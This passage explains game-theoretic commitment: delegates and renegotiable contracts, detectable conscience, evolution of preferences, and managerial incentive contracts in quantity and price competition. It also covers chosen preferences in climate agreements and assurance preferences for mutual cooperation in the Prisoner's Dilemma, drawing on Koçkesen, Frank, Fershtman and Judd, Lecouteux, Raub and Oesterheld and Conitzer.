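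When both players can hire delegates, more threats become credible. Koçkesen (2007), in *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, shows that hidden contracts on both sides can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game in which each player gets more than its minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the other could hold it. If only one player can hire, the other must act optimally at every point, but if both can, each can be represented by someone who would carry out a threat even when doing so lowers that player's own payoff. Some of these outcomes are Pareto improvements on the subgame perfect one, so Koçkesen concludes that delegation can be a means of cooperation as well as a weapon.

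Hidden contracts can support only Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can hire representatives, and each can assure the other that its representative has orders to cooperate, but both representatives will defect as long as the orders stay hidden.

### Rewriting the contract

Suppose that the responder in the Ultimatum Game has hired a tough delegate and the proposer makes a low offer anyway. The contract requires the delegate to refuse, so the responder gets nothing from the game. If the responder and the delegate cancel the contract and accept the offer, they have an extra $1 to divide. They will do so if they can, and a proposer that expects this will offer low from the start.

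The same problem arises in other games. A threat changes the outcome only if the player would not want to carry it out, and in exactly those cases the player and its representative can both gain by rewriting the contract. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that if the two can renegotiate at any time without cost and have the same information, delegation cannot commit the player, even if the original contract was public. Obstacles to renegotiation can restore the commitment. In the Ultimatum Game, rewriting is worth at most $1, so the threat can survive if a new contract costs at least that much and hiring the representative is still cheap enough to be worthwhile.

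Secrecy and timing also matter. If Player 1 in the simultaneous Temptation Game publishes a contract for R but can secretly replace it before play, Player 2 is in the same position as if it had never seen the contract, and Katz's argument applies again. A contract can keep its strategic value if the parties finish renegotiating before everyone learns the final terms. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies two competing firms whose owners hire managers to choose output. The owners can revise the managers' contracts, but only until the contracts become common knowledge at the start of the managers' game. The owners can use these contracts to coordinate on many more outcomes, including the one that maximises joint profit.

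The player's own ignorance is a more surprising source of friction. In *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) assume that a player sees its delegate's action but not the opponent's earlier move, so its contract can depend only on the delegate's action. In their ultimatum game, an accepted low offer gives the proposer 2 and the responder's side 1, an accepted high offer gives them 1 and 2, and a refusal gives both nothing. The delegate keeps whatever the responder's side wins and owes the responder 2 if it accepts an offer or 0.5 if it refuses.

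After a high offer, the delegate breaks even by accepting and loses 0.5 by refusing, so it accepts. After a low offer, it would lose 1 by accepting and 0.5 by refusing, so it refuses. The proposer therefore offers high. If the proposer did offer low, the delegate would want to renegotiate, but it would gain only if it paid the responder less than 1.5 under the new contract. The responder can't see the offer and believes it was high, so it expects 2 from the existing contract and turns the delegate down. The threat to refuse a low offer therefore remains credible.

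Gerratana and Koçkesen contrast this with a game that looks similar. Player 1 chooses left or right, and then Player 2's delegate chooses left or right. If both go left, Player 1 gets 2 and Player 2 gets 1. If both go right, Player 1 gets 1 and Player 2 gets 2. If they differ, both players get nothing. Player 2 would like the delegate to go right whatever Player 1 does, which would force Player 1 to go right too. For the delegate to go right even after Player 1 has gone left, the contract must charge it 2 for going right and at least 3 for going left.

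This time the arrangement fails. If Player 1 goes left, the delegate stands to lose 2 under the original contract. It can instead offer Player 2 a flat 2.5 for the freedom to choose either direction, then go left, collect 1 and lose only 1.5. Player 2 accepts without needing to know Player 1's move, because it gets 2.5 either way instead of the 2 it expected. The only outcome that survives renegotiation is the one the players would have reached without a delegate. In the ultimatum game, the delegate could never offer the responder more than it already expected without ending up worse off. Here it can, because it would lose so much under the original contract.

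Earlier work, which Gerratana and Koçkesen review, relied on other frictions. In Dewatripont's 1988 model, a firm signs a public contract with its union to keep a competitor out of the market. By the time the union can propose new terms, the firm has private information, which can hinder renegotiation enough for the original contract to deter entry. Bensaid and Gary-Bobo reached a similar conclusion in 1993 for games in which the player and its agent cannot freely transfer utility to each other, so one may be unable to compensate the other for a change. Caillaud and colleagues (1995) studied public contracts that the parties could secretly renegotiate before a simultaneous game, with the agent receiving private information afterwards. Whether the public contract still had any effect depended on how each side's best action responded to the other's and on whether one side's action helped or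 harmed the other.

### A conscience that others can detect

A changed character is attractive as a commitment, if other people can recognise it, because there is no second party with whom to renegotiate it. The economist Robert Frank developed this idea in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). He points out that a blush may expose a lie and cause great embarrassment, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. Frank treats people's tastes as something to explain, and models which tastes would emerge if they had to help people bind themselves to actions that will later look unattractive.

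The Temptation Game can show how imperfect detection leads to a mixture of character types. Suppose that in a large population of Player 1s, a share h have a conscience and always refrain, while the rest are opportunists who always play T. Each meets a Player 2 who can read faces with 90% accuracy, so a Player 1 with a conscience looks honest 90% of the time and an opportunist does 10% of the time. The types that earn more, measured by the true utility function, become more common over time.

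Player 2 leaves access free if it thinks the chance of a conscience is above 1/5. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an honest-looking partner has a conscience is

0.9h / (0.9h + 0.1(1 − h)),

which is above 1/5 if h is above 1/37, or about 3%. For a dishonest-looking partner, the corresponding threshold is 9/13, or about 69%. The population can therefore be in three different situations.

If more than 69% of people have a conscience, Player 2 trusts everyone, even those who look dishonest. Opportunists then get 5 and people with a conscience get 4, so opportunists spread. Between 3% and 69%, Player 2 trusts only those who look honest. People with a conscience then average 3.6, because a tenth of them look dishonest and get nothing, while opportunists average 1.4. The share with a conscience therefore rises to 69%, where the population settles. There, Player 2 is indifferent between trusting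 and refusing people who look dishonest, and trusts them just often enough (11 times in 16) for the two types to earn the same.

At this mix, a Player 1 of either type averages about 3.9 and Player 2 averages about 3.1, compared with 1 and 2 in the default. Detectable consciences make both sides better off on average, but they aren't a Pareto improvement for every pair, because a Player 2 that trusts an opportunist gets 1 instead of the default 2. Full honesty can't last, because Player 2 would then stop paying attention to faces.

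When fewer than 3% of people in the model are honest, most honest-looking partners are opportunists, so Player 2 controls access whoever it meets. People with a conscience then get 0 and opportunists get 1, so honesty dies out. A conscience can therefore be very profitable once enough people have one, yet fail to spread from a handful of people.

Detection might also be accurate but expensive. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a summary of Frank's argument, states that a higher cost of detecting character leads to a higher proportion of defectors. The same game gives this result if Player 2 can learn a partner's type for a small fee k. If Player 2 trusts everyone instead, it loses 1 point for each opportunist it meets, so the fee is worthwhile only if opportunists make up more than a share k of the population. When they are rarer, Player 2 stops checking and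 they multiply. Once their share rises above k, Player 2 checks again and honest players do better than opportunists, so the share settles at k.

### Which preferences survive selection

Frank's argument concerns one type of disposition, but the same question applies to any preferences. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) consider individuals who meet at random to play a two-person game. Each acts on its own subjective preferences, but selection depends on the objective payoffs. The subjective preferences correspond to the adopted utility function and the objective payoffs to the true one, except that the preferences are selected rather than deliberately chosen. An outcome is stable if the preferences that produce it are not displaced when small numbers of individuals with different preferences enter the population.

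Dekel and colleagues find that when individuals can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, a population of defectors is vulnerable to newcomers who like to do whatever their partner does. These newcomers defect against the defectors and get a payoff of 1, the same as everyone else, but they recognise each other and can cooperate to get 3 each. When preferences are invisible, the newcomers can't tell whom they have met. If they are rare, they expect defection and defect too, so their preferences gain them nothing.

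When players can't see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the objective game. Every strict equilibrium, in which each player has only one best response, is stable even if it is inefficient. This closely resembles Katz's result about contracts, for much the same reason. Nobody can react to a preference they can't see, so it can change only its owner's behaviour, and selection removes any change that makes the owner play worse.

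Dekel and colleagues also let individuals observe their opponents' preferences with some probability between zero and one. For outcomes in which nobody randomises, their conclusions about the two extremes mostly still hold when the probability is close to zero or one. One notable exception is that some inefficient strict equilibria are stable when preferences are unobservable but stop being stable if there is any chance of observation.

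The default in the Temptation Game is harder to displace than that, at least by a conscience that always refrains. Suppose a rare Player 1 has such a conscience, and Player 2 has probability r of recognising it with certainty. That Player 1 averages 4r, while opportunists get 1, so the conscience spreads only if r is above 1/4, the same threshold as for a contract that might leak. Above that threshold, being rare doesn't hold the conscience back, unlike in the example with the faces, because Player 2 never mistakes an opportunist for an honest partner.

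## When players change their utility functions for their own gain

A commitment can be visible, binding and permanent and still harm the other players. Each player adopts a utility function to raise its own true payoff. Whether the others also gain depends on the game, and in Chicken they usually don't.

### Chicken as a contest of commitments

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
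| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Suppose Player 1 adopts a utility function with a flat bonus for Dare. Without the bonus, Dare gives it 2 more than Swerve if Player 2 swerves, but 10 less if Player 2 dares, so any bonus above 10 makes Dare strictly dominant. Player 2 then gets −9 from daring and 1 from swerving, so it swerves. Player 1 gets 5, the highest payoff in the table. In the version Collins tells in *Strategic moves and commitment*, the driver rips out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window.

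If the drivers would otherwise have played the random equilibrium, each would have averaged about 2.7, so Player 2 is worse off with 1. Player 1's commitment helps both of them only if they were likely to crash without it.

Player 2 can adopt the same function. If both do, both dare, and each gets −9 by its true utility function. The choice of utility functions is therefore a game in its own right. If we assume that drivers who both keep their true functions play the random equilibrium, its payoffs are:

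| | Adopt | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Keep** | 1, 5 | 2.7, 2.7 |

Choosing a utility function is again a game of Chicken, because each driver wants to adopt the new function if the other keeps the old one, and to keep the old one if the other adopts the new one. If the drivers also randomise this choice, each adopts the new function with probability 7/37, or about 19%, and gets an average payoff of about 2.35. The chance of a crash rises from 2.8% to about 5.4%. Both drivers would be better off on average if neither could commit.

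The order of moves matters. If Player 2 sees the steering wheel fly out before it has committed, it keeps its own wheel and swerves. Two commitments lead to a crash only if each driver makes one before seeing the other's. Unfortunately, each driver wants to be first, and the hurry makes this more likely. Committing early also means giving up the chance to react. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi credit Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) with a simple model of this trade-off, in which two firms choose when to move. (The drivers could instead agree to replace the crash with something milder, but that takes both of them.)

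Lecouteux (2017), in *Micro-microfoundations*, uses Chicken to model the 2015 Greek debt negotiations. Athens can accept austerity or refuse it, and Brussels can give aid or withhold it. If Athens accepts and Brussels gives aid, each gets 2. If only one side concedes, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither does, Greece defaults and both get 0. Yanis Varoufakis, the Greek finance minister and a game theorist, wrote that the point of the talks was to "forge new motives". Lecouteux interprets this as Athens adopting a utility function that values austerity at 0 whatever Brussels does, and refusal at 3 with aid and 1 without. Refusal is then dominant for Athens, so Brussels does best to give aid.

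However, several eurozone members made clear that aid would depend on austerity, which Lecouteux reads as an attempt at the same kind of commitment. If both sides had kept their commitments, Greece would have defaulted. Greece implemented an austerity plan after Varoufakis had resigned. He may have been sincere, but his colleagues did not share his commitment.

### Managers who sell too much

Firms face a similar problem when their owners hire managers. William Baumol suggested in 1958 that real firms might maximise sales instead of profit. In the 1980s, economists including John Vickers asked whether owners who care only about profit might want this. In the model of Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, two owners simultaneously choose contracts, and then two managers who know both contracts compete. Each contract rewards a mixture of profit, with weight α,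 and sales revenue, with weight 1 − α. If each unit costs c to make, the manager maximises

α · profit + (1 − α) · revenue = profit + (1 − α)c · quantity.

So a weight on revenue has the same effect as a bonus of t = (1 − α)c for each unit sold. Profit is the owner's true utility function, and the manager acts on the adopted one. The bonus doesn't raise the firm's costs, because the owner sets the fixed salary so that total pay matches what the manager could earn elsewhere.

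Suppose the firms sell the same product, and the price minus the unit cost is 15 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the quantities they sell. Manager 1 maximises q₁(15 − q₁ − q₂) + t₁q₁. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q₁ = (15 + t₁ − q₂)/2,

and the same formula holds for Manager 2 with the labels swapped. Solving the two together gives

q₁ = 5 + (2t₁ − t₂)/3 and a profit per unit of 5 − (t₁ + t₂)/3.

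If neither owner pays a bonus, each firm sells 5 units at a profit of 5 per unit, so each makes 25.

If only Owner 1 pays a bonus, its profit is (5 + 2t/3)(5 − t/3), which is highest at t = 3.75. Firm 1 then sells 7.5 units and Firm 2 cuts back to 3.75. Profit per unit falls to 3.75, so Owner 1 makes about 28.1 and Owner 2 about 14.1. If Firm 2 still sold 3.75 units, Firm 1 would make more profit by selling less, but Firm 2 cuts back only because the bonus gives Firm 1's manager a reason to sell more.

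Even a tiny bonus benefits Owner 1. With t = 0.1, Owner 1 would lose only 0.0025 if Firm 2 kept selling 5, because Firm 1's profit was highest when it also sold 5, and a small deviation from that maximum barely reduces profit. But Firm 2 cuts back slightly, so Owner 1 gains about 0.16 overall.

Owner 2 has the same incentive. Given Owner 2's bonus, Owner 1's best choice is t₁ = (15 − t₂)/4, so the bonuses are best responses to each other when both are 3. Each firm then sells 6 units at a profit of 3 per unit and makes 18. If we allow only bonuses of 0 and 3, the owners' choice looks like this:

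| | No bonus | Bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **No bonus** | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| **Bonus of 3** | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the bonus corresponds to Defect. If the contracts were hidden, Katz's argument would apply and both firms would stay at 25.

With larger distortions, the choice can become a game of Chicken. Brady (2025), in *Sales or Profits*, studies firms whose managers first choose whether to maximise profit or sales, and then choose quantities. A manager who maximises sales revenue ignores the unit cost c, which amounts to a bonus of t = c. If c is 3, the table above still applies. If c is 6, a lone sales maximiser makes a profit of 27 and its rival makes 9, while two sales maximisers make 7 each. A firm therefore earns more by maximising sales if its rival maximises profit (27 against 25), but less if its rival maximises sales (7 against 9).

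Fershtman and Judd also show that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows. In this example, the bonus with n firms is 15(n − 1)/(n² + 1), which is 3 for two or three firms and about 1.3 for ten. A monopolist pays no bonus, because it has no rival to influence.

### Managers who charge more

Now suppose the firms sell different products and compete on price. Firm 1 sells 33 − 2p₁ + p₂ units at price p₁ when its rival charges p₂, and production costs nothing. Each owner can make its manager treat every unit as if it cost some amount s, for example by deducting s from the manager's pay for each sale. Manager 1 then maximises (p₁ − s₁)(33 − 2p₁ + p₂), which gives

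p₁ = (33 + 2s₁ + p₂)/4.

Without these charges, both prices are 11. Each firm sells 22 units and makes 242.

An owner that chooses s₁ is in effect choosing p₁, knowing that Manager 2 will respond with p₂ = (33 + 2s₂ + p₁)/4. Substituting this into Firm 1's profit gives

p₁(41.25 + s₂/2 − 1.75p₁), which is highest at p₁ = (41.25 + s₂/2)/3.5.

If Owner 2 imposes no charge, Owner 1 wants a price of about 11.8, which requires a charge of about 1.47. Firm 2 responds by raising its price to about 11.2. Owner 1 makes 243.1 and Owner 2 makes 250.7, so this is a strict Pareto improvement for the owners, even though Owner 1 acted only for its own benefit. Owner 2 gains much more because its rival's price has risen and it hasn't had to distort its own.

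If both owners impose a charge of 1.5, both prices are 12, since (33 + 3 + 12)/4 = 12. The formula for Owner 1's preferred price also gives 12, so neither owner wants a different charge. Each firm sells 21 units and makes 252. (Fershtman and Judd's mixture of profit and revenue can't produce this charge when costs are exactly zero, because profit and revenue are then equal. Their formula approaches 1.5 as the unit cost approaches zero.)

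| | No charge | Charge of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **No charge** | 242, 242 | 250.9, 243.1 |
| **Charge of 1.5** | 243.1, 250.9 | 252, 252 |

Each owner again has a dominant choice, but this time both end up better off. They still earn much less than they could together. The best common price is 16.5, which would give each firm about 272 and would require both owners to impose a charge of 8.25. But if Owner 2 imposed that charge, Owner 1 would do best with a charge of only about 1.6, earning about 294.

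Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, reaches the same conclusions. Delegation moves firms closer to perfect competition when they compete on quantity, and closer to collusion when they compete on price. Customers' interests are therefore opposite to the owners', since the price falls by 2 in the first market and rises from 11 to 12 in the second. Customers aren't players in either game, so a Pareto improvement for the players can still harm customers.

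### Strategic substitutes and complements

Players' actions are *strategic substitutes* if each player wants to do less when the other does more, and *strategic complements* if each wants to do more. Quantities are substitutes in the quantity market because a manager sells half a unit less for every extra unit the rival sells. Prices are complements in the price market because a manager raises its price by 0.25 for every increase of 1 in the rival's price.

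To see why this matters, start from a Nash equilibrium under the true utility functions, in which the players choose x₁ and x₂. Suppose Player 1 adopts a function that changes its action by a small amount dx, and let r be the slope of Player 2's best response. Player 1's action was already optimal, so the direct effect of the change on u₁ is negligible. What matters to Player 1 is how Player 2 reacts:

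change in u₁ ≈ (∂u₁/∂x₂) · r · dx.

Player 2's action was optimal too, so its own adjustment has a negligible effect on u₂. What matters to Player 2 is what Player 1 has done:

change in u₂ ≈ (∂u₂/∂x₁) · dx.

Player 1 chooses the direction that makes the first change positive. In each market, the players' effects on each other have the same sign, since higher sales hurt the rival in one and higher prices help it in the other. Whenever the two effects have the same sign, the change in u₂ has the same sign as r, so a self-interested commitment helps the other player if r is positive, as with complements, and harms it if r is negative, as with substitutes.

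When actions are complements, players can also gain by committing to do less. Suppose two countries in an arms race each want to match the other's weapons, and each is worse off when the other has more. A country would gain by committing to fewer weapons, because its rival would then build fewer too. The rival would also benefit.

### Where the rule doesn't apply

The rule fails if Player 1's action helps Player 2 while Player 2's action harms Player 1. Fershtman and Judd mention a market in which one firm sets a price and the other sets a quantity. The price setter's owner wants to commit to a lower price to make the other firm produce less, and the lower price hurts that firm. The quantity setter's owner wants to commit to a lower quantity to encourage the other firm to raise its price, and the lower quantity helps that firm.

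Even with substitutes, one side can gain when both commit. In the quantity market, suppose Firm 2's unit cost is 4 higher than Firm 1's. Without delegation, Firm 1 makes 40.1 and Firm 2 makes 5.4. When both owners choose their best bonuses, Firm 1 makes 42.3 and Firm 2 makes 0.7. Firm 1 gains because the bonuses nearly drive Firm 2 out of the market.

Sometimes a small commitment doesn't help. Suppose two players spend effort to win a prize of 100, and each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one spends x, the other's best response is 10√x − x, which rises until x = 25 and then falls. Each player spends 25 in equilibrium, where the slope is zero, so a player can't gain by making itself slightly keener or lazier. A large commitment doesn't help either, because a player that commits to x and expects a best response gets 10√x − x, which is also highest at 25.

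Finally, the derivation assumes small changes from a known equilibrium, but many games in this subject have only a few actions or several equilibria. Chicken fits the pattern, because daring becomes less attractive when the other driver dares, and a commitment to dare usually hurts the other driver. The Temptation Game fits less well, because Player 2 benefits when Player 1 refrains if access is free but is hurt if access is controlled. For games like these, the earlier condition on Player 2's best responses is a safer test.

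### Players who choose their preferences

In these examples, the players can adopt only particular kinds of utility function, such as one with a bonus per unit. Lecouteux (2013), in *Choosing one's preferences*, builds a more general model in which players can choose their preferences before playing a game. He finds that they commit whenever the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium that isn't a Nash equilibrium. In the quantity market, for example, a firm that could commit to its output first would sell 7.5 instead of 5, so its owner wants to change the manager's goals. In the contest for the prize, a player that moved first would still choose 25, so it has no reason to change its utility function.

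Lecouteux also finds that there is always an equilibrium choice of preferences that leads to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. An example shows why this holds when nobody randomises in that Nash equilibrium. Suppose each manager in the quantity market cares only about selling exactly 5 units. Neither owner can then influence the other's manager, so each wants its own manager to sell the best response to 5, which is 5. Both owners make 25, and neither gains by changing its manager's preferences.

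Fershtman and Judd noticed the same possibility for contracts that dictate a quantity. If owners know demand in advance, they have good reason to settle on such contracts, since both make 25 instead of 18. Fershtman and Judd therefore think their result is plausible only if demand or costs are uncertain when the owners write the contracts. An owner then wants a manager who can respond to conditions that the owner can't see, and a manager with this freedom will also respond to the rival's contract. This worry doesn't arise in the price market, because the owners make more with incentive contracts than with fixed prices and so have no reason to switch.

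The third result in Lecouteux's 2013 paper is that choosing preferences leads to cooperative behaviour in *supermodular* games, a formal version of games with strategic complements. His 2017 paper analyses this with a simpler family of preferences. Each player i adopts

vᵢ = uᵢ + σᵢuⱼ,

where σᵢ is the weight it gives to the other player's true payoff. A positive weight makes the player cooperative, and a negative weight makes it aggressive. In a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game, the best weight equals the slope of the other player's best response. A player therefore behaves as if it cared about the other player exactly as much as the other player's action responds to its own.

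We can apply this to the two markets. In the quantity market, a manager with weight σ sells (15 − (1 + σ)qⱼ)/2, so the slope is −(1 + σ)/2. Setting this equal to σ gives σ = −1/3. In the price market, the slope is (1 + σ)/4, which gives σ = 1/3. The resulting profits per firm differ from the ones above:

| | True utility functions | Bonus or charge per unit | Weight on the rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
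| **Quantities** | 25 | 18 | 21.1 |
| **Prices** | 242 | 252 | 255.2 |

The owners in these markets gain or lose depending on the type of game, by an amount that depends on which functions they can adopt. Fershtman and Judd leave out contracts that depend on the rival's results, partly because firms know less about their rivals' profits than about their own. They also warn that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits could be illegal, since it would clearly help the firms collude.

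The link between complements and cooperation depends on some conditions. Lecouteux's proof for symmetric games assumes that each player's own action affects its marginal payoff more strongly than the others' actions do, and that the players choose the same weights. A supermodular game might also have an equilibrium in which everyone is aggressive, because negative weights can turn complements into substitutes. In that equilibrium, each player would be aggressive only because the others were, and Lecouteux thinks players are unlikely to reach it. He also doesn't specify how the players keep their commitments, and says that his results apply only if they can, for example through contracts or evolutionary pressure.

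Players can become aggressive even when each one's action benefits the other, as with a public good. Suppose two players contribute to a project, and each extra contribution is worth less as the total grows. If one gives less, the other gives more, so contributions are substitutes. Each player then has a reason to care less about the other, because a player who cares less will contribute less, and the other will make up part of the difference. Both do this, so the total falls below what it would have been if neither had changed its utility function.

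Lecouteux argues that international climate agreements face this problem. In his model, two countries benefit from their own production and suffer from their combined pollution. Suppose country i's payoff is

100qᵢ − qᵢ²/2 − (3/8)(q₁ + q₂)².

The best common output is 25, which gives each country 1,250. If both maximise their true payoffs, each produces 40 and gets 800. If they can first choose how much weight to put on each other's payoffs, each chooses −1/3, produces 50 and gets 0.

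A tax of 37.5 per unit of output would bring production down to 25 if the countries kept their true utility functions. But it wouldn't change how each country reacts to the other, so they would still choose −1/3 and produce 31.25. The tax would have to be 50 to bring production down to 25.

Lecouteux prefers a sanction under which the country with the lower national tax on production pays the other in proportion to the difference between the two taxes. At the right rate, when both countries produce 25, a small change in one country's output doesn't affect the other's payoff, because the payment offsets the pollution. Neither country then gains from influencing the other, and production stays at 25 even if both can adopt new preferences.

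## Utility functions that reward mutual cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that adopts an unconditional preference for cooperating gets 0 if the other player keeps its true utility function. It can avoid this by adopting a utility function that favours cooperating only if the other player cooperates too. Oesterheld and Conitzer trace this idea to *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974) by the economist Amartya Sen. Raub (1990) developed it into a formal model in *A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations*.

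### Assurance preferences

Suppose a player adopts a function that swaps its true payoffs for defecting against a cooperator (5) and for mutual cooperation (3), and leaves the other two alone. These are *assurance preferences*, because the player now wants to cooperate if it is sure that the other will. If both players adopt them, their representatives play this game:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
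| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each representative prefers to cooperate against a cooperator (5 to 3) and to defect against a defector (1 to 0). The newcomers in Dekel and colleagues' evolutionary model, who like to do whatever their partner does, would behave the same way.

If neither player adopts these preferences, both defect and get 1. If only Player 1 adopts them, Defect is still dominant for Player 2, and Player 1's best response is to defect as well. Both still get 1, so Player 1 loses nothing by adopting them alone. The same is true for Player 2.

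If both players adopt utility functions that reward mutual cooperation, (Cooperate, Cooperate) becomes an equilibrium and gives each player a true utility of 3. (Defect, Defect) is still an equilibrium. In a third, random equilibrium, each representative cooperates with probability 1/3, and each player's true utility averages about 1.9. Of the three equilibria, only mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is a strict Pareto improvement on it.

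If we assume that two representatives with assurance preferences will cooperate, the players' choice of utility function looks like this:

| | Adopt | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Keep** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Adopting the new utility function is never worse for a player than keeping the old one, and it is better if the other player also adopts. If the new function instead made a player prefer cooperating whatever the other did, the upper right cell would be 0, 5 and the lower left 5, 0. The players would then face the original Prisoner's Dilemma when choosing their utility functions.

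### Which equilibrium the representatives play

The case for adoption depends on what happens when both players adopt. The usual assumption, called *payoff dominance*, is that if one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, the representatives will play it. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this reasonable here, but it doesn't follow from the definition of Nash equilibrium.

A weaker assumption is enough for both players to benefit: their representatives always play the same equilibrium as each other, and sometimes that equilibrium is mutual cooperation. If the representatives play (Cooperate, Cooperate) with probability x and (Defect, Defect) otherwise, each player expects 1 + 2x, which is above the default for any positive x. But if Player 1's representative expects cooperation while Player 2's expects defection, Player 1 gets 0.

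No choice of utility functions can both protect each player from exploitation and prevent mutual defection from being an equilibrium. To be safe from exploitation, a player needs a function under which Defect is the best response to Defect. If both players have such functions, (Defect, Defect) is an equilibrium.

The order of moves can solve this problem, though. If Player 1's representative moves first and Player 2's representative sees the move, a Player 2 representative with assurance preferences will copy it. Player 1 then gets 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so its representative cooperates even if it has kept Player 1's true utility function. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player's commitment is a strict Pareto improvement, provided that the player who commits moves second.

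It can also help for players to adopt new utility functions in turn when they will then act simultaneously. Once Player 1 has bound itself to assurance preferences, Player 2 can safely adopt an unconditional preference for cooperating. Cooperate is then dominant for Player 2, and Player 1's best response is also Cooperate, so (Cooperate, Cooperate) is the only equilibrium.

### How strong the preference should be

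Swapping the two payoffs shifts Player 1's comparison between cooperating and defecting against a cooperator by 4 points, since mutual cooperation gains 2 and one-sided defection loses 2. More generally, let b be the size of this shift. Defecting against a cooperator is truly worth 2 more than cooperating, so b has to be above 2. If the representative thinks the other will cooperate with probability q, it gains b − 2 by cooperating against a cooperator and loses 1 by cooperating against a defector. It therefore cooperates if

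(b − 2)q > 1 − q, that is, if q > 1/(b − 1).

With a shift of 2.1, the representative must be about 91% sure that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself, so even slight doubts could lead both sides to defect. The threshold is 1/3 with the swap and 1% with a shift of 101.

A large shift makes cooperation easier to reach but exposes the player to opponents who cooperate only occasionally. If Player 1's representative cooperates and the opponent cooperates with probability q, Player 1's true payoff averages 3q, which is at least the default of 1 when q is at least 1/3. With any shift up to 4, a representative that estimates q correctly never brings its player's average below 1. The swap is the strongest version that is safe in this sense. With a shift of 101, the representative would cooperate with someone who cooperates 2% of the time, and Player 1 would average 0.06.

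Adopting assurance preferences protects a player's default payoff, but it doesn't guarantee that the other player will adopt them too. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that it is an equilibrium for both players to do so, under reasonable assumptions about the representatives' rationality. If Player 2 chose preferences that favoured defecting, Player 1's representative would defect as well. This addresses the case where Player 2's representative always defects, but Player 2 might do better with a utility function that makes its representative randomise.

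Suppose Player 1 has made the swap, and Player 2 adopts its true utility function plus 19 points for cooperating against a defector. Player 1's representative then wants to match the other's action, while Player 2's wants to do the opposite, so there is no pure equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, Player 1 cooperates with probability 9/10 and Player 2 with probability 1/3. Measured by their true utility functions, Player 1 averages about 1.1 and Player 2 about 4.0, which Player 2 prefers to the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

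Mutual adoption is therefore an equilibrium only if something excludes such functions. The players might be able to choose only between assurance preferences and their true ones, or the representatives might never randomise. A smaller shift reduces the problem, since Player 2's average payoff from this kind of exploitation is at most 5 − 2/(b − 1), or about 3.2 with a shift of 2.1. But a smaller shift also makes it easier for doubt to prevent cooperation.

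### Raub's general model

Raub considers what he calls "problematic" social situations, with any number of players, in which individually rational behaviour leads to a result that is not Pareto-optimal. In his *preference adaptation game*, the players independently and intentionally modify their preferences, then play the original game with the new ones. He shows that the modified preferences can generalise Sen's.

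As Oesterheld and Conitzer present Raub's model, each player may choose any utility function over the original outcomes, and everyone sees all the chosen functions before acting. Players can't make their choice of function depend on the others' choices. The model assumes that the default outcome is known, as is how people with assurance preferences would play. Raub then looks for Pareto improvements on the default that are equilibria in the choice of preferences.

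With more than two players, it matters how many others have to cooperate before a player wants to join them. Suppose three players can each contribute to a project. A contribution costs the contributor 3 and gives 2 to every player, including the contributor, so a player always does better by 1 by not contributing. By default nobody contributes and everyone gets 0. If all three contributed, each would get 3.

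Suppose each player adopts a bonus of 2 for contributing, which applies only if both of the others contribute. All three contributing is then an equilibrium, because a player would get 5 by contributing, including the bonus, and 4 by stopping. If one player keeps its true utility function, it won't contribute, so the other two have no reason to either, and that player gets 0 instead of 3. So if the other two adopt the bonus, each player wants to adopt it too, provided that all three would then contribute.

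This incentive disappears if the bonus applies whenever at least one other player contributes, because two adopters can then sustain cooperation without the third. They get 1 each, while the third player gets 4 without contributing, more than the 3 it would get by joining them. The stricter condition makes everyone's participation necessary, but a single player who refuses or fails to understand the scheme then prevents the other two from gaining anything.

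### Where the condition comes from

Oesterheld and Conitzer compare Raub's approach with their own in an appendix to *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In both, players change the utility functions that their representatives maximise. But in Raub's model, a player's new function must by itself give the other players a reason to adopt their new functions. Assurance preferences do this because a representative with these preferences defects against anyone who defects.

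In Oesterheld and Conitzer's own work, the contract provides the condition. It can state that a representative will use the new function only if the other player has given a matching instruction. The new function then doesn't have to protect its owner from exploitation, and it can serve another purpose. The appendix describes Raub's paper as arguably very early work on program equilibrium, with utility functions as the programming language. (The best-known programs of this kind cooperate with exact copies of themselves and defect against everyone else.)

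Utility functions are a limited way to commit to mutual cooperation. An assurance function refers only to actions, so its owner's representative has to predict what the other representative will do, whereas a program can check what instruction the other player has given. Two players with assurance preferences may therefore still both defect, while two copies of the simple program always cooperate.

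In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can be confident that the default outcome is (Defect, Defect), so they know that mutual cooperation would improve on it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, however, are mainly interested in games whose default outcome is hard to predict.

In Chicken, if a driver swaps the values it assigns to daring alone (5) and to both swerving (3), Swerve becomes dominant, because it was already the best response to Dare. The driver then swerves whatever the other does, even though the change was meant to make it swerve only if the other does. If only one driver adopts this function, the other dares and gets 5, leaving the adopter with 1. If both adopt it, each gets 3. This is better for both than the equilibrium in which they randomize, which gives each about 2.7, but a driver that would have got 5 by default is worse off.

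### Paying agents to reach a target

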